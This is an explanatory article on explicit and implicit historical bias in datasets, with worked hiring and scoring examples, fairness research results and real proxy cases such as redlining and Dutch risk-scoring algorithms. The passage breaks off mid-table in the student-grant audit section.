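# Explicit and implicit historical bias in datasets, and how proxies carry it into models

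## What are explicit and implicit historical bias in a dataset?

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts increasingly rely on machine-learning models when making decisions about people. These models are programs that find patterns in records of past cases and apply them to new ones. If employers used to turn away women, or lenders used to turn away members of an ethnic minority, the records contain that pattern along with the useful ones. Historical bias refers to unwanted group differences in data that come from past conditions or decisions, and that exist even when the people who compiled the data sampled and recorded everything accurately.

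Historical bias in a dataset is explicit when one value of a protected attribute is associated with better outcomes. A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as sex, race or age, for which law or ethics restricts treating people differently. The bias is implicit when it appears in other recorded facts that correlate with a protected attribute, as a postcode may correlate with ethnicity. Such facts are usually called proxies.

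The records are normally kept in a table with one row per person. Some columns hold features, the facts that a model receives as input, which for a loan applicant might be income, credit history and family status. One column holds the label, the recorded outcome that the model should predict, such as whether the bank approved the loan. Supervised training searches for the rule that best reproduces the labels from the features. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) describes a common version, in which the program looks for the function f that minimizes the sum of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², where xᵢ is the features of person i and yᵢ is that person's label. The sum doesn't depend on whether a label was fair, so if a bank once refused a good applicant out of prejudice, the refusal counts as the right answer for that row.

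### Bias in accurate data

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, argue that historical bias can arise even if "data is perfectly measured and sampled", so better record-keeping would not remove it. It arises when the world, as it is or was, leads a model to produce harmful results. An earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), gives image search as an example. In 2018, women made up 5 percent of Fortune 500 chief executives. An image search for "CEO" that returned women 5 percent of the time would match that figure, but people could still reasonably object to it. Whether they should is a judgement about values, which is why the earlier version calls historical bias a "normative concern with the state of the world".

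Disparities with different causes need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag compare two imaginary projects. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves, because the original data had too few women. A colleague trains a model to rate job candidates from their résumés, using human assessors' past ratings, and finds that it rarely rates women as suitable. He also adds more records of women, but the model doesn't improve, because the assessors marked women down in the new records as well as the old ones.

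The colleague's problem can be classed as either measurement bias or historical bias. Suresh and Guttag treat a human rating as an imperfect measurement of true ability, which makes the problem measurement bias. Hellström and colleagues class labels taken from real past decisions, such as a bank's old loan approvals, as historical bias. Both descriptions can be right about the same column, because a label that accurately records whether a firm hired someone may be badly wrong about whether that person was suitable. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), a work on modelling and reducing bias, discusses an earlier scheme that sorts bias by whether it is historical or measurement bias and by whether it affects features or labels. In that scheme's mathematics, historical and measurement bias have the same effect on the label, so *ProbLog4Fairness* gives them a single parameter when it generates artificial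 data. For features, the two stay separate.

*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) illustrates that separation with a recipe for artificial loan data. Each simulated person has a salary, a city zone and an underlying score that determines the true label. Coefficients representing historical bias lower the salary, the quality of the zone or the score of people in one group. The recipe then adds measurement error as noise and offsets in what the lender observes. A woman whose salary is low because of historical bias actually earns less, so even an error-free payroll record would show the lower salary.

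### The explicit and implicit forms

The distinction between explicit and implicit bias in tabular data owes much to Gonzalo Nápoles of Tilburg University and his collaborators. In *A fuzzy-rough uncertainty measure to discover bias encoded explicitly or implicitly*, Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri (2021) asked whether bias attached to age or gender in a well-known German credit dataset was also present in the other columns. They took the idea of implicit bias from earlier data mining research, where Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer had published a method against "direct and indirect discrimination" in 2012, and Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini had worked on discriminatory rules in 2008.

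Nápoles, Grau and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling implicit bias with fuzzy cognitive maps*, say that explicit bias, which they equate with direct discrimination, occurs when protected features influence decisions. Implicit bias, or indirect discrimination, occurs when non-sensitive features that strongly correlate with protected ones influence decisions, to the disadvantage of an underprivileged group. Hoitsma, Nápoles and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating implicit and explicit bias in structured data without sacrificing accuracy*, distinguish the two more briefly, by whether protected features influence decisions directly or indirectly. Güven, Nápoles and colleagues (2025), in *AI in Support of Diversity and Inclusion*, give everyday examples. Bias is explicit when a man is more likely to get a loan than a woman with similar finances. Implicit bias can enter through the number of years someone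 has worked, which roughly indicates their age.

An invented hiring record shows both forms at once. A firm has considered 200 applicants, 100 men and 100 women, and the men and women are equally well qualified. The record notes each applicant's sex, whether the applicant ever took a career break, and whether the firm hired them. Grouped into four lines, it looks like this:

| Sex | Career break | Applicants | Hired | Hiring rate |
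|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | No | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Man | Yes | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Woman | No | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Woman | Yes | 80 | 24 | 30% |

The firm hired 60 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women. That gap of 30 percentage points is the explicit bias, and anyone can find it by comparing the two rates. Career breaks did not affect the firm's decisions. It hired 60 percent of men and 30 percent of women, whether or not they had taken a break.

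Now suppose that someone deletes the sex column, perhaps with the best of intentions, before passing the record on. What remains is this:

| Career break | Applicants | Hired | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| Yes | 100 | 36 | 36% |

There is now an 18-point gap between people with and without a career break, although the firm never considered breaks. Men make up 80 percent of the applicants without a break and 20 percent of those with one, a difference of 60 points, and 60 percent of the original 30-point gap is 18 points. More generally, when past decisions depended on sex alone, the gap in the remaining column equals the gap between the sexes multiplied by the difference in the share of men between the column's two values. A closer correlation between breaks and sex would preserve more of the bias. If every woman and no man had taken a break, the full 30-point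 gap would remain after the sex column was deleted.

Deleting the sex column also destroys evidence of how a firm made its decisions. Imagine a second firm that actually considers breaks and ignores sex. It hired 54 percent of applicants without a break and 36 percent of those with one, with the same rates for men and women. The two firms' records are identical once the sex column is removed. With the column, they show that among applicants without a break, the first firm hired men at twice the rate of women, while the second hired both at the same rate. The second firm still hired about 50 percent of male applicants and 40 percent of female applicants, because more of the women had taken breaks.

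Under a strict reading, the 2022 definition of implicit bias fits only the second firm, because only there did a non-sensitive feature influence the decision. But Nápoles and colleagues also reason that when a protected feature correlates with an unprotected one, the unprotected one encodes part of the bias, as at the first firm. This looser reading is more useful for anyone about to train a model on the data, because a model that receives only the shortened table has the same 18-point gap to learn from in either case.

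A dataset can contain both forms of bias. The first firm's full table has a gap in the sex column and a second column from which one can guess sex fairly well. Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri found the same mixture in the German credit records and concluded that a binary split into explicit and implicit bias is "too narrow", because a protected feature can matter in its own right while other features also encode part of it.

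### Bias in data and bias in people

Explicit and implicit bias have an older and better-known meaning in psychology, where the terms describe people. Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019), in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?*, define explicit bias as bias that a person deliberately expresses, for instance in a questionnaire. Implicit bias is an inner preference that the person is unaware of or does not truthfully report. The standard test for implicit bias, the Implicit Association Test, measures reaction times. A subject presses one key for flowers or pleasant words and another for insects or unpleasant words, then the pairings switch, so that insects share a key with pleasant words. Someone who answers faster under the original pairing has, by this measure, an implicit preference for flowers. Psychologists use the same procedure with typical names or photographs of Black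 and white Americans.

Wang and colleagues applied the psychological meaning to large collections of text. This adds to the confusion, because "explicit bias" and "implicit bias" describe a dataset there too. They scored the sentiment of sentences that name a group and, separately, of sentences that mention typical members of it. In English Wikipedia, the two scores pointed in opposite directions for African Americans and European Americans. They were still trying to recover the writers' attitudes, whereas the distinction for tabular data concerns only which column a pattern is in.

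The literature on tabular data has not separated the meanings of implicit bias. Nápoles and colleagues write that implicit bias is also called unconscious bias, and describe it as expressing unintentional forms of discrimination. The 2021 paper explains the intuition behind implicit bias by citing an article in *Mind & Language* on implicit bias in the psychological sense, alongside one on data mining.

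The hiring record shows why this is a mistake. Suppose the manager of the first firm sincerely believed in equal treatment and did not know he was marking women down. His bias was implicit in the psychologist's sense, but the trace it left in the data, 60 percent against 30 percent in the sex column, is explicit. Now suppose a manager wanted fewer women, knew he could not say so, and screened out people with career breaks to get the same result. He acted on a conscious prejudice and left an implicit bias in the data. *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Grau, Nápoles and colleagues, 2023) introduces the distinction with the example of redlining, in which financial institutions treat residents of minority neighbourhoods less favourably, so that place of residence can serve to discriminate against ethnic minorities. A lender can do that on purpose.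 The column in which a bias appears is therefore poor evidence of what the decision-maker intended.

### What a group difference does not settle

The invented applicants were equally qualified by assumption, but people in real records may not be, so a difference in outcomes between groups does not by itself show that anyone treated a group unfairly. Suppose the job legally requires a licence, 60 of the men and 30 of the women hold one, and the firm hired every licence holder and nobody else. The hiring rates are again 60 and 30 percent, even though the firm treated men and women with the same licence status identically.

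*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) defines conditional statistical parity, which is one way to make the comparison fairer. It requires that both groups receive the favourable decision equally often among people with the same "legitimate" attributes, L, which are those a decision-maker may properly take into account. For the hiring record, this means P(hired | man, L) = P(hired | woman, L), where P is a probability. The licence example passes, and the original hiring table fails if L is qualification. *Quantifying and modeling explicit and implicit bias in pattern classification* (Koutsoviti-Koumeri, 2025) builds a similar condition into explicit bias itself, which it describes as similar people receiving different treatment with regard to a sensitive feature.

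The difficulty then lies in choosing L, because somebody has to judge whether a licence is a legitimate requirement, and the formula does not settle that. If training schools used to turn women away, the licence column itself carries historical bias, and conditioning on it hides the unfairness. Equal hiring rates are also weak evidence of fairness. If the women had been better qualified than the men, a firm that hired 45 percent of each group would have treated the women worse.

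Nápoles and colleagues report that in the German credit records, 137 of the 371 applicants under 30 (about 37 percent) have the label "bad credit", compared with 42 of the 169 applicants between 41 and 52 (about 25 percent). They take this as a sign that the records favour younger applicants less, which is true as a description of the labels. But the counts fit two explanations equally well: prejudice against the young, and young borrowers having more trouble repaying. Choosing between them takes information about how the labels came about.

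Three questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether the labels are biased, meaning they contain systematic errors against one group. The second is whether the features can reveal who belongs to the group, an ability called proxy capacity. The third is whether a model uses that information when it produces its output, which is called proxy use. In the hiring record, guessing "woman" for every applicant with a career break and "man" for everyone else is right 160 times out of 200, compared with an expected 100 for a coin toss, so the career-break column has considerable proxy capacity.

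The answers can differ. If the firm had drawn lots, career breaks would reveal sex just as well, but the hiring decisions would contain no bias for them to carry. If breaks were equally common among men and women, the firm's refusals would be as unjust as before, but the shortened table would show no gap between people with and without a break. A model that received only the result of a typing test would not use career breaks, however much they reveal. Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri quantify implicit bias as the largest correlation between a protected feature and an unprotected one. This measures only proxy capacity, so it would be the same for the biased firm and for the firm that drew lots.

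## How does a model learn a bias from an attribute it never sees?

A model that never receives a person's sex can still give women lower scores if the labels in the training data were lower for women and the remaining features differ between women and men. Any feature that helps distinguish women from men then also helps predict the labels, so using it reduces the model's error.

A model can learn a bias from an attribute it never sees if other features, alone or together, hold the same information. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists it in an appendix titled "Catalog of Evils", where a decision-maker replaces an explicit test for membership of a protected group with one that is "in practice, essentially equivalent". This defeats "fairness through blindness", also known as unawareness, the practice of leaving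 the protected attribute out of a model's inputs. The paper's example is advertising based on months or years of someone's online activity. Deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile would almost certainly not hide that a man is gay, because an earlier study had predicted whether men were gay from the sexual preferences of their male friends. Dwork and colleagues add that such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it exists.

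Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, described to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission a hypothetical employer that consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges and historically Black colleges. A program trained on those decisions may learn to discriminate against some female and Black applicants, because it "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth". Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, write that this discrimination is almost always an unintended result of using the algorithm, which makes its source hard to find and to explain to a court. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) likewise argue that such discrimination can arise without intent when group membership helps to predict the target.

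In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a 2018 report for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius follows Barocas and Selbst in treating biased labels and proxies as separate routes to discrimination. Either can cause discrimination on its own, but a model normally needs both to learn a past penalty on an attribute it never receives.

### A worked example

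Suppose a firm has 200 employees, 100 men and 100 women, who all do equally good work. The assessors gave every man a score of 70 and every woman a score of 65, taking off 5 points because she was a woman. They ignored part-time work, which 60 of the women and 10 of the men had done at some point. The firm deletes the sex column and fits a linear regression that predicts the score only from whether an employee has ever worked part-time.

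| Ever worked part-time | Women | Men | Share of women | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 10 | 86% | 65.71 |
| No | 40 | 90 | 31% | 68.46 |

With a single yes-or-no feature, the model minimizes squared error by predicting each group's average score. The coefficient for part-time work is the difference between the two averages, about −2.75. Part-time work itself had no effect on the scores, and a regression that also included sex would give it a coefficient of zero. But someone inspecting the model without sex could easily conclude that working part-time had lowered employees' scores by almost three points.

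The regression uses part-time work because it reduces the model's error. A model with no features would predict the overall average of 67.5 for everyone and miss by 2.5 points each time, giving a mean squared error of 6.25. Adding part-time work as a feature lowers that to 4.53. If the firm checked the model against other employees' scores from the same assessors, it would see a similar improvement and might reasonably think the model was working well.

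The model gives the lower prediction to 60 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men. Women's average prediction is therefore lower than men's by 2.75 × 0.5, or about 1.37 points, and this gap is 27 percent of the original penalty.

The penalty also falls on different people. The model predicts 65.71 for the ten men who worked part-time, more than 4 points below their recorded score, and 68.46 for the 40 women who never worked part-time, about 3.5 points above theirs. The model's inputs don't distinguish these women from most of the men, so they escape much of the penalty. The part-time men bear some of it because their inputs resemble those of the other women.

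A difference of 1.37 points can have a large effect or none, depending on how the firm uses the predictions. If it promotes everyone with a predicted score above 67, it promotes 90 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. If the cutoff is 65, it promotes everyone.

### How much of the bias gets through

The 27 percent figure is also the R-squared from a regression of sex on part-time work, the share of the variation in sex that part-time work accounts for. The two figures are always equal in a setting like this one.

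To see why, let w be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, so that each recorded score is y = 70 − 5w. Let ŵ be the best linear prediction of w from the features that the model has. Since y is a linear function of w, the best linear prediction of y is the same function of ŵ:

ŷ = 70 − 5ŵ

In the example, ŵ is the share of women on each line of the table, and 70 − 5 × 0.857 gives 65.71, as before. The program has no separate step that estimates anyone's sex, but its predictions are identical to those of a program that estimated the probability that each employee was a woman and subtracted 5 times that probability from 70.

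The gap between the average predictions for men and women is therefore 5 times the difference between women's average ŵ and men's. Because w is either 0 or 1, that difference equals Cov(ŵ, w) / Var(w), the covariance of ŵ and w divided by the variance of w. Least squares leaves an error, w − ŵ, that is uncorrelated with ŵ, so Cov(ŵ, w) is the same as Var(ŵ). This gives

predicted gap = 5 × Var(ŵ) / Var(w) = 5 × R²

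The predicted gap equals the bias in the labels multiplied by a measure of proxy capacity. This also holds for the earlier hiring record, where career breaks account for 36 percent of the variation in sex. A regression trained on the shortened table would predict hiring rates 10.8 percentage points apart for men and women, compared with 30 points in the firm's actual decisions.

Real scores usually reflect some merit too. Suppose the assessors still took 5 points off for women but also rewarded employees in proportion to their sales, and the model receives each employee's sales. The gap between its predictions for men and women is then the proper reward for any difference in their sales plus the biased part, which is still 5 × R². The R² now comes from predicting sex with all the features, including sales. If women sold less on average, low sales would partly indicate that an employee is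 a woman, so the regression would overstate how much sales matter, and this legitimate feature would carry some of the penalty.

Adding a feature can never lower R-squared in the training data, and a feature that says something new about sex raises it. Suppose the firm's records contain several features like part-time work, each true of 60 percent of women and 10 percent of men, and unrelated to one another among people of the same sex. The share of the 5-point penalty that reaches the predictions grows quickly:

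| Number of such features | R-squared | Predicted gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.37 |
| 2 | 43% | 2.16 |
| 5 | 65% | 3.27 |
| 10 | 79% | 3.96 |
| 20 | 88% | 4.42 |

None of these features identifies women reliably, but twenty of them together do so well enough to restore most of the bias.

More flexible models can also use combinations of attributes that a linear regression misses. For example, a firm might have two sites, each with a day shift and a night shift, and all four shifts the same size. At one site, women make up 80 percent of the night shift and 20 percent of the day shift, and at the other it's the reverse. Neither the site nor the shift alone helps predict an employee's sex, so a linear regression on the two columns would find nothing. A decision tree, which can treat each combination of site and shift separately, would guess correctly for 80 percent of employees.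 The rule above still applies if R-squared refers to the best possible prediction of sex, linear or not. Here it is 36 percent, so 1.8 points of a 5-point penalty would remain. *Hidden Bias*, an interactive explainer from Google's PAIR research team, illustrates the same problem with simulated students. In the simulation, a sexist college culture once lowered women's grades, and a model with enough detail about each student "can still synthesize a proxy for gender out of other variables".

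Prince and Schwarcz expect proxy discrimination to become a bigger problem as AI improves and datasets grow. Their argument depends on an assumption also used in the table above, that every new feature adds information. But a large dataset doesn't necessarily reveal everything, because some features repeat others. A second column recording part-time work under another name, for example, would leave R-squared at 27 percent.

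Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, tested how well other data predict race, using the records of more than 5 million American primary-care patients. They trained a program to predict patients' recorded race from probabilities based on their names and addresses. Then they added more than 1,000 features, including insurance plans, allergies, diagnoses and medical procedures. They judged the predictions partly by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The average AUC across racial groups rose only from 0.893 to 0.907, even though the researchers had picked many of the diagnosis codes for their known or measured association with race.

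This is good evidence that the columns in a large dataset can give overlapping clues. Proxies are still a concern, though, because names and addresses alone revealed a great deal. Cheng and colleagues also describe an analysis of Boston mortgage applications in which ordinary credit-pricing inputs predicted race better than ZIP codes did, so the best-known proxy in a dataset may not be the strongest.

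### Experiments with deliberately biased labels

The formula covers the simple case in which every woman receives the same penalty. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of the mechanism on real data. They took existing datasets, made one group's labels worse by a known amount, trained ordinary models without the protected attribute, and measured how much worse the models treated that group.

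The experiments used seven datasets. Five were tables: Adult (census records, used to predict who earns more than $50,000), Compas (reoffending by criminal defendants), Crime (violence in American communities), Folktables (employment) and the German credit records. The other two were collections of medical images: chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and photographs of skin conditions (Fitzpatrick17k). Adult appeared twice, once with sex as the protected attribute and once with marital status, which makes eight pairs of dataset and attribute.

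In each pair, the positive label is the one that tends to benefit the person, such as a good credit risk or no reoffence. For the medical images, it is the presence of disease, because a diagnosis leads to treatment. Ceccon and colleagues changed a proportion f of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training and tuning data, but left the test data unchanged. They trained the model ten times for each setting and compared the two groups' true positive rates. A group's true positive rate is the share of its members with a positive label in the test data whom the model also classed as positive. The gap is the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's.

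They measured proxy strength by training a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from the main model's input features. This classifier's AUC is called the sAUC, where 0.5 means the features predict the attribute no better than chance and 1 means they predict it perfectly. In the worked example, part-time work has an sAUC of 0.75.

The table shows the results for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images, from the strongest proxies to the weakest.

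| Dataset and attribute | sAUC | Gap, labels unchanged | Gap, 20% flipped | Gap, all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.989 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime, race | 0.985 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.895 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German credit, age | 0.794 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
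| Compas, race | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables, race | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The four pairs with an sAUC above 0.9 ended up with the four largest gaps. They also had the largest increases, although two of them already had large gaps before the labels were changed. On Adult, with sex as the attribute, the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21 when a fifth of women's positive labels were wrong, and to 0.55 when all of them were. On Folktables, it rose from 0.05 to 0.09, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance with this model.

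The number of altered labels doesn't explain the difference between those two. Women are about a third of the people in Adult, and few of them have the high-income label, so flipping all of those labels changes under 4 percent of the dataset. In Folktables, it changes between 5 and 6 percent.

On Adult, the true positive rate for women fell from 0.53 to 0.05 when all their positive labels were flipped, while the rate for men fell only from 0.61 to 0.60. The model had enough information to confine the penalty almost entirely to women. On Folktables, the true positive rate fell from 0.79 to 0.66 for the disadvantaged group and from 0.83 to 0.75 for white people. A model that can't separate the groups well spreads the penalty across both, as happened with the men who had worked part-time.

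A small gap can therefore coexist with much worse predictions for both groups. On Compas, the gap was slightly smaller with all labels flipped than with none, but the rate fell from 0.85 to 0.22 for white defendants and from 0.68 to 0.07 for Black defendants. Another model, a support vector classifier, reached a gap of exactly zero on the same data because it no longer gave a favourable prediction to anyone who deserved one. Weak proxies kept the models from singling out the disadvantaged group, but the bad labels still harmed that group.

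### Removing features one at a time

Comparing Adult with Folktables can't show whether proxies cause the difference, because the datasets differ in many other ways. Ceccon and colleagues also varied proxy strength within each dataset. They repeatedly removed the feature most correlated with the protected attribute, retrained the models, and measured how steeply the gap rose as they flipped more labels. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues' shorter account of the work, *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, gives the sAUC after each removal. It fell from 0.93 with 13 features to 0.56 with five on Adult, and from 0.68 with 15 features to 0.55 with seven on Folktables. As sAUC fell, flipped labels widened the gap less in both datasets, and the change was bigger on Adult, where the proxies started out stronger.

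The Adult figures are also a good illustration of redundant encoding. Removing the six features most correlated with sex lowered sAUC only from 0.93 to 0.78. Removing a seventh, less correlated with sex than any of those six, took it down to 0.57. Much of the information about sex had survived in a feature that a simple ranking by correlation put well down the list. (The other ways of searching for proxies have their own strengths and gaps.)

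This experiment is more convincing than the comparison between datasets, but a feature that helps to predict sex may also help to predict income. Part of the smaller effect could therefore come from the model getting worse at predicting income once the feature is removed. Ceccon and colleagues had a method that avoids this problem. They add an artificial feature made from the protected attribute plus random noise, and strengthen the proxy by reducing the noise. They used this method to check whether sAUC detects proxies, but not to measure how proxies change the effect of biased labels.

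### Missing people and wrong labels

Another common explanation for unfair models is that the training data contain too few members of the disadvantaged group, but Ceccon and colleagues found that this had a much weaker effect than biased labels. They removed 20 percent, 80 percent or all of the group from the training data while keeping its members in the test data. On Folktables, the gap stayed at 0.05 even when the training data contained only white people. On Adult, with marital status as the attribute, the gap shrank from 0.36 to 0.29 when they removed all unmarried people.

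There were exceptions. With sex as the attribute on Adult, the gap grew from 0.08 to 0.21 when the training data contained no women. With a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, it grew from 0.10 to 0.30. The X-ray model's gap rose from 0.01 to 0.06. Still, removing 80 percent of the women from Adult had little effect, whereas mislabelling 20 percent of the successful women more than doubled the gap.

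A model can learn a penalty on women only from records in which women have lower labels than similar men. Each wrongly low label strengthens the link between the proxies and the bad outcome. If the records of women are missing, the model applies to women what it learned from men, which may fit them badly but contains no penalty from biased assessors.

Ceccon and colleagues suggest that when labels are even mildly biased, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data entirely may be better for that group. With 20 percent of labels flipped, exclusion produced a smaller gap in six of the eight pairs. But the difference was larger than its standard deviation across runs only for marital status on Adult, so the evidence for this advice is weak. They also warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion, and recommend saving scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged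 groups for testing models.

### What counts as an unbiased test

All these gaps depend on test data that Ceccon and colleagues call unbiased, meaning random samples of the original dataset to which they added no bias. But the original datasets may already reflect historical bias. In Adult, 31 percent of men and 11 percent of women earn more than $50,000, and the Compas records come from a justice system in which police watch some neighbourhoods more than others. The experiments therefore measure only the effect of added bias. They can't show how biased the labels were at the start, and Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

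The artificial bias is also simpler than most real prejudice, because it gives every positive label in the disadvantaged group the same chance of being flipped. A real assessor might be harsher on mothers or women in senior jobs than on other women. Features that reveal those subgroups would then matter more than features that reveal sex overall.

Outside an experiment, nobody has clean labels to test against. Ceccon and colleagues point out that label bias can easily go unnoticed when training and test data share it. If they had also flipped labels in the test data, the models would have been scored as correct for many of the women they wrongly marked down.

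### When a strong proxy does no such harm

If the labels contain no penalty, the formula gives a gap of zero however well the features reveal sex. Of the eight pairs, the X-rays come closest to this case. A classifier can identify sex from the images almost perfectly, with an sAUC of 0.998, yet with the original labels the model found disease in 46 percent of the men and 44 percent of the women whose records showed it. Training doesn't encourage a model to use what an image reveals about sex unless it helps predict the label. These rates can't rule out bias in the records, because a disease that doctors missed more often in women would also be missing from the test labels.

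A strong proxy also adds no bias of this kind when the other features already account for the whole link between the protected attribute and the label. Cheng and colleagues note that a model trained without the attribute is then equivalent to one trained with it. The second firm in the earlier hiring example, which considered career breaks and ignored sex, is such a case. A model trained on its records would still favour men, but because it had learned the firm's actual rule, not because it had recovered a hidden penalty on women.

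Whether such a model is acceptable is a harder question. Barocas and Selbst describe how the company Evolv found that an employee's distance from work was one of the best predictors of how soon they would leave. Because of residential segregation, distance can also correlate strongly with race, and Evolv decided not to use it, though the prediction may have been entirely accurate. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, observes that accurate decisions will often involve features that correlate with protected attributes, and that there is no obvious way to determine how strong a correlation must be to be worrying.

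Accurate labels don't guarantee a fair model either, because the features can be biased. In Google PAIR's second simulated example, an interviewer underrates college applicants from poorer families. The labels are the students' later grades, which are fair because they don't depend on income. A model that receives only the interviewer's rating will still predict grades that are too low for poorer students, because it can't distinguish a weak candidate from a good one whom the interviewer marked down.

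## Which recorded facts have served as proxies in real decisions?

Addresses, surnames, birthplaces, colleges and language skills have brought information about race, ethnicity or sex into real decisions. The evidence is less complete than in an experiment because outsiders seldom see the records. For instance, a case may show clearly that a model used a proxy but not whether the labels were biased.

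### Where people live

Redlining was the practice of refusing or restricting mortgages in whole US neighbourhoods, typically because Black people lived there. In the late 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities by lending risk and coloured the lowest grade red on its maps. Its survey form for each neighbourhood had spaces for the percentage of Black and foreign-born residents, and surveyors usually gave the lowest grade to neighbourhoods with a sizeable Black population. The Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, told its appraisers to treat racial mixing as a threat to property values.

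The bias was explicit on the surveyors' forms, which had a separate line for race, and implicit on the maps. A loan officer with only a map could turn down a Black family based on their address and its colour on the map, without recording anyone's race. The surviving forms are unusually good evidence because they give the graders' reasons. Historians disagree about how much the maps themselves changed lending, since many lenders avoided Black neighbourhoods before the maps existed.

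An address helps predict race only if people of different races live apart. Suppose a town has 1,000 households, 200 of them Black and the rest white, in four districts of equal size. If every district is 20 percent Black, knowing a household's district doesn't help predict its race. But if 160 of the Black households live in one district with 90 white ones, a household there has a 64 percent chance of being Black, compared with about 5 percent elsewhere. A lender that refuses all applicants from that district rejects 80 percent of the town's Black households and 11 percent of its white ones.

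Law and contract helped make American cities resemble the second version of the town. Until 1948, courts enforced clauses in property deeds that prohibited sale to Black buyers, and owners and estate agents also turned Black families away on their own initiative. Congress banned housing discrimination in 1968, but neighbourhoods change slowly and families pass on housing wealth, so a person's address can still indicate their race.

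Neighbourhood is still used in serious decisions elsewhere too. Dutch probation officers used a formula called OXREC about 43,500 times a year to estimate whether a suspect or offender would commit another crime. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026) reports in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms") that the probation service removed migration status from the formula before adopting it in 2018, because including it would have distinguished directly by ethnicity. The service kept a neighbourhood score and the person's income as inputs.

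In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could reveal ethnicity, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain districts. The probation service replied that the Dutch version did not ask about ethnicity, and the responsible minister said that the score reflected socio-economic status. The inspectorate pointed out that neither explained why the score could not also be a proxy for ethnicity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes both neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality.

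This is reasonable evidence of proxy capacity, but nobody has shown that OXREC gave people with a migration background higher scores than they should have had, and the probation service never investigated whether it did. The service did report that the neighbourhood score changed the estimated probability of reoffending by only 0 to 2 percent on average, which suggests little proxy use. The inspectorate argued that an input with so little effect probably doesn't improve the predictions much either, and so is hard to justify. The effect of income is unknown.

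The service's director, Jessica Westerik, said it had taken the 2020 warning "very seriously" but that there had been enough scientific evidence to treat neighbourhood and income as relevant, according to Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). The state secretary for justice partly agreed, accepting in answers to the lower house of parliament that such factors correlate with reoffending and that ignoring them could make the estimates less realistic, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026).

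The probation service paused OXREC on 12 February 2026. The inspectorate had also found software errors, which it estimated put about 21 percent of people in the wrong category for general reoffending, usually one too low. In its response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security said the service would examine whether the two inputs discriminate, and that it expected to report to parliament in the autumn.

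### How far students live from their parents

A much better measured Dutch case concerns student grants. Between 2012 and 2023, the Education Executive Agency (DUO) looked for students who claimed the grant for living away from home while living with their parents. It gave each student a risk score based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents scored higher.

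People wrote this system's criteria directly instead of training it on past cases, and the criteria happened to single out an ethnic group. The Dutch data protection authority found that the criteria came from "experience and common sense" without objective justification, according to a summary by DataGuidance, a legal information service. Because the score had no biased labels to learn from, the earlier formula for how much of a label penalty carries into a model doesn't apply.

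After concerns arose, DUO asked the national statistics office for figures on students' origins. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, used these figures to check the scores of 214,599 students from 2014. They first used a program to divide the students into groups that DUO scored differently, without giving the program data on anyone's background. They then estimated how many students in each group had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe.

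| Group | Students | Rated high risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

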